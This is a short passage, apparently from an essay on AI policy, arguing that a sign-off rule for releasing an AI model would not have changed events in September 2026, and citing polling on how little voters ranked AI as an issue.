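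This design would still not have guaranteed a different outcome in September 2026, when the president was calling the alarm a hoax. An official who agreed with him could have signed the release and given reasons, with little to fear from voters unless the model then did harm. AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters that month, even after a sharp rise, according to figures from the pollster David Shor that Mowshowitz reprints.
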